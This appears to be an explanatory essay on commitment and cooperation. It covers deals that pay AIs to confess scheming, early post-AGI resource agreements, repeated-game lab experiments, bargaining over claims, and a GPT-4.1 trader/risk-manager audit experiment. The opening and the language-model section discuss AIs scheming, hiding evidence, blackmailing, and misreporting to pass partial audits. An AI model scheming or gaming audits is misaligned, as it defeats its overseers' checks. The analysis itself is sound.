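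A reward for confessions might encourage misbehaviour. Transformer warns that if a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Confessing may also be risky for the AI. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that an AI that reveals bad intentions gives its developer a reason to modify it or not to release it.

### Who would keep the promise?

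An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a developer that fails to pay. Under Nardo's scheme, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, the developer instead signs contracts with people the AI trusts. These people publicly recommend that the AI cooperate, and the developer owes them the money if the AI cooperates. They also promise to spend the money as the AI asks, although no court would enforce that promise.

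If courts enforce the contract 90% of the time and the trusted person keeps the promise 80% of the time, the AI has a 72% chance of benefiting. Dividing the money among several people doesn't raise the average payment, but an AI with diminishing returns would value the lower risk. One reader suggested leaving the money with an escrow agent so that nobody would be tempted to keep it, but the developer would then have to put up the money immediately.

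Other readers questioned the whole idea. Stephen Fowler worried that it would make blackmail by AI systems more credible and suspected that every major government would find it unacceptable. A government could block a payment that the developer still wanted to make. Raphael Roche doubted that an AI would expect fair treatment from human courts. *Agenda* adds that no company can commit a civilisation's resources, so a promise of even 2% of the future would depend on people who never agreed to it.

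Redwood Research considers credible commitment the main obstacle but is tentatively optimistic. It suggests paying immediately whenever an AI's improvement is easy to verify. Small deals of this kind are the easiest to defend because they don't depend on future governments or the AI's unseen conduct, but they can't secure years of good behaviour.

### Should anyone fix the shares early?

Countries might also want to divide future resources before anyone knows how much there will be or who will control them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

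If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to both countries, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units. Each would therefore gain from the even split, even if it might not hold. If a breakdown left a country with 1 unit, the deal would need about a 54% chance of holding to be worth accepting. A country with linear preferences would refuse even a guaranteed 5,000, since the gamble averages 5,000.5.

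The countries have to agree before either knows it will win, and the winner may then abandon the agreement, like Fearon's rising state. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly deter it if it could soon control almost everything. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI systems with incentives to break the law would make promises to keep such an agreement even harder to believe.

Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could break away in a single move, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. Shorter agreements would require less trust. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if one side is stronger when they renegotiate, it can demand a larger share, so both may race to become the stronger side. Forethought is unsure whether an agreement could last, though more hopeful than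 not.

In private deals over future wealth, escrow can't hold a windfall that doesn't exist yet, and common-law courts generally won't enforce the sale of income from a contract nobody has signed.

Even an enforceable agreement could be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who divide future resources early may also not understand what they are giving away, and may have no way to earn it back. Forethought still favours allowing some early deals, with safeguards such as a cap of perhaps 10% on the future resources anyone can stake.

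Another safeguard would let a judge cancel deals that were clearly foolish when the parties made them. This protects people who misjudged the terms, but it also makes anyone who has to perform first less certain of getting what they were promised. If such a rule cancelled 40% of deals like the one between A and B after A had delivered its water, A would expect only 18 units in return for its 20, and would refuse to trade even with an honest B.

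## What happens in experiments when players see less?

Economists have paid people to play repeated games in a laboratory to test whether cooperation can last when signals are noisy. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) kept the game the same and varied only what the players could see.

The 206 subjects at New York University played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Mutual cooperation paid each player an average of 42.2 points a round, and mutual defection paid 19.8. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector averaged 50.2 and the cooperator averaged 11.8. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. After each game, the players got new partners.

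Sixty-six players saw exactly what their partner had done. The rest got a signal of their partner's action that was wrong 10% of the time. In the public version, with 68 players, both partners saw both signals. In the private version, with 72 players, each player saw only the signal about their partner's action.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
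| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. A lenient strategy is one that doesn't always punish a single bad signal.

The players cooperated as often with private signals as when they saw everything. In theory, private signals should have made cooperation much harder, because players who expect cooperation dismiss bad signals as noise. The players also cooperated significantly more in the first round than people do when they play such games only once, so ordinary kindness can't fully explain the result.

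Players may have avoided the problem because they had good reason not to expect everyone to cooperate. In the private version, 39% of players defected in the first round, so a bad signal in that round meant an 85% chance that the partner had defected. Sekiguchi's solution creates the same kind of doubt by having players randomise at the start, and Aoyagi and colleagues note that a varied population can have the same effect as a randomising opponent. The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly, though, because players with a discount factor of 0.9 are too patient for the simplest version of Sekiguchi's plan.

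### How players used the signals

Aoyagi and colleagues estimated what share of players used each of 15 strategies. When players saw everything, the most common were always defecting (31%), tit for tat (18%) and the grim trigger (12%). With private signals, always defecting was still the most common (27%), followed by a counting rule (20%). A player who follows this rule keeps a running total between −2 and 2, adding one for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperates unless the total is negative.

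The total starts at zero, so a bad signal in the first round leads to defection, but a bad signal that follows a good one doesn't. This makes sense if the partner does the same thing every round. A good signal and a bad one then cancel out, and the chance that the partner is a defector returns to the original 39%.

The players' reactions fit the belief-free equilibria less well. In the simplest equilibrium of that kind, players have to react more strongly when signals are noisier, because a defection is then less likely to produce a bad signal. Cooperation should be about 29 percentage points lower after a bad signal than after a good one when actions are visible, and about 37 points lower when signals are noisy. The actual differences, averaged over players, were 35 points with visible actions, 25 with noisy public signals and 30 with noisy private ones. In the second round alone, they were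 18, 24 and 31 points, which is closer to the predicted order, though they weren't statistically distinguishable. A 2013 experiment by Matsushima and Toyama found that players reacted more strongly when signals were more accurate, which also goes against the prediction.

In the published version of their paper, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that players' changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise. After every game, the players learned everything that both had done and seen, which the users of a reservoir do not. This probably made it easier for the players to adjust, because they could find out how often a bad signal had been a false alarm.

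The game also made cooperation fairly easy to sustain. If actions were visible, a grim trigger would support it at any discount factor above 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the 60/40 split of the reservoir. Earlier experiments suggest that people cooperate at high rates only when the discount factor is well above the theoretical minimum.

Noise did more harm in a 2009 experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, in which both players saw the same number, which didn't show who had defected. This setup is much closer to the shared gauge at the reservoir. Cooperation fell steadily as the number became noisier. The players adjusted sensibly, waiting for worse readings before they punished and returning to cooperation after less encouraging ones, but this didn't make up for the noise.

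Cooperation also breaks down when people keep changing partners. John Duffy and Jack Ochs had players switch partners every round within groups of 6 or 14. Each player saw what their current partner did, but not what happened in other pairs. In theory, the distrust a defection would spread through the group could still deter players from defecting, but these groups couldn't sustain cooperation, while fixed pairs could.

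### Giving the benefit of the doubt

A player may see an action clearly and still not know whether the other player meant it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 people at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main versions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not their partner's.

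| Benefit to the partner | Chance of a reversed choice | Cooperation | Lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 40% |

With a benefit of 3 points and no errors, these players would have been patient enough to sustain cooperation, since a grim trigger requires a discount factor of only 0.67. The errors make constant defection the only equilibrium. People cooperated much less in this version, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory they still cooperated about a third of the time.

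If both players always try to cooperate and the error rate is 1/8, at least one of them will appear to defect in 23% of rounds. A grim trigger would end cooperation after about four rounds on average. Most cooperative players avoided this by waiting for two or three defections before responding. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Some were also willing to cooperate again after punishing their partner, although this was less common than waiting to punish.

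Tit for two tats, in which a player punishes only after two defections in a row, was a popular strategy. About a fifth of players used it when the benefit was 8 points. It isn't an equilibrium in any version of the game, because a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round. If B used it at the reservoir and there were no errors, A could take 90 units one season and 60 the next. A would average 75 units and B only 25, as little as B would get in a permanent conflict.

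Fudenberg and colleagues looked for players who alternated in this way and found no significant number. Alternating is risky when some opponents respond to the first defection. Leniency therefore worked well in this population, but it could leave players worse off if people learned to recognise lenient partners.

The players also ignored a strategy that evolutionary models had favoured: cooperate whenever both players made the same choice in the last round. This strategy was an equilibrium when the benefit was 8 points, but it requires players to cooperate right after both have defected, and the researchers suspected most people would find that strange.

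In every version, a substantial minority of players seemed to defect all the time, even where this earned less than cooperating. The researchers think these players hadn't yet learned how others were behaving. Generosity doesn't seem to explain who cooperated. When players could later give money to a stranger, their choices were only weakly related to whether they had cooperated in the games where cooperation paid well. A later team successfully replicated the experiment, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications.

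### Do people divide in proportion to claims?

The players in these games had nothing to negotiate, because the rules fixed what each would get from cooperating. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied bargaining over a division instead. They told 45 pairs of students in Vienna to imagine running two departments of a firm. In each pair, the student who did better on a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points, and the other a claim to 830. A dice roll then usually cut the budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, which was too little to pay both claims.

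The students had 15 minutes to agree on a division by exchanging offers over a computer network. If they failed, neither got any of the money. The claims didn't strengthen either student's bargaining position, so Nash's solution would give each student 1,025 points. The rules for dividing by claims give different results.

| Rule | Higher claim | Lower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,025 | 1,025 |
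| Equal awards | 1,220 | 830 |
| Proportional | 1,367 | 683 |
| Equal losses, contested garment | 1,440 | 610 |

In similar earlier experiments without claims, almost every pair split the money equally. Here, although the firm no longer honoured the claims, they influenced the opening offers, the concessions and the final agreements. Students with the lower claim felt strongly obliged to accept less than an equal share.

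Before bargaining, all the students privately wrote down what they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The agreements closely followed these judgments. Pairs whose judgments conflicted took longer to agree, which was one reason many pairs settled only at the last minute.

The experiment is good evidence that people care about claims that have no legal or strategic force. It doesn't show that they prefer the proportional rule, because the equal-awards and equal-losses rules also give more to the student with the higher claim. A proportional rule for pay cuts would reduce everyone's pay by the same percentage, but Gächter and Riedl mention that when United Airlines was close to bankruptcy in 2002 and 2003, its pilots took a temporary cut of 29% and its lower-paid flight attendants took a cut of 9%.

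### Imitating stubborn bargainers

When Chlaß and Miettinen let people bind themselves to a demand, most demanded about half. But their players could see that a commitment was binding. In many negotiations, one side can't tell whether the other is unable to back down or only pretending.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (*Bargaining and Reputation*, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's (2000) model of this situation. In the model, some bargainers always insist on the same demand. Someone who thinks the other side may be one of them has a reason to give in rather than wait. An ordinary bargainer can therefore gain by making the same demand and refusing to move, as long as the other side doesn't do the same. When the experimenters introduced stubborn bargainers, the human players imitated them, broadly as the model predicts.

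This suggests that the demands people commit to depend partly on which kinds of stubbornness seem believable. If some water users were known to insist on a proportional share, others might benefit from demanding the same. But if the stubborn users insisted on their full claims, imitating them would make agreement harder.

### An experiment with language models

AI agents can also bargain on partial information. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 act as a trader and a risk manager. The trader knew the purpose of the trade it proposed, and the manager could approve or reject the trade. In one version, the manager saw only the proposal. In the other, the trader added a short explanation and a few claims that the manager could check, for example that the risk was within the firm's limit.

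The manager audited only some proposals and sometimes checked only some of the claims. A trader who misreported was therefore taking the same kind of gamble as someone who hides a pump from inspectors.

About half of the trades were close to the limits. Without checkable claims, the manager rarely approved these trades, and the agents' joint payoff collapsed. With the claims, approvals recovered, and the manager still let few bad trades through, even when it made few checks and the trader had a strong incentive to misreport.

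Part of this result was built into the experiment. The rules told the manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked checkable claims, unless they were comfortably within the limits. All of the borderline trades were acceptable, so making no claims was bound to do badly. The low number of bad approvals is also hard to interpret. If it stays low however often the manager audits, the reason may be that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to cheat, rather than that the audits deterred it.

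The approval rules would work the same way with a newer model, but the trader might be less honest. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and a more capable model might be better at writing false claims that pass the checks or noticing when checks are rare. The two agents also had no resource to divide, signed no contracts and couldn't read each other's code, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI agents would find the matching programs that the theorems on conditional commitment describe.

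### What the experiments leave out

None of the experiments described here combined an agreed proportional division, conflicting claims and private monitoring. The students in Vienna had conflicting claims, but they received exactly what they had agreed on, so they could not take more. The players with private signals could cheat, but they had equal payoffs and no conflicting claims.

These features could make each other worse. Under the 60/40 split, B is more tempted to grab than A, so A has more reason to believe a bad reading. B may also think that 40 units is less than it deserves, which could make it quicker to take extra water and to read a doubtful signal as proof that A is doing the same. In the laboratory, leniency kept cooperation going among players who would each get the same amount by cooperating. It might not survive between parties who already disagree about what is fair.
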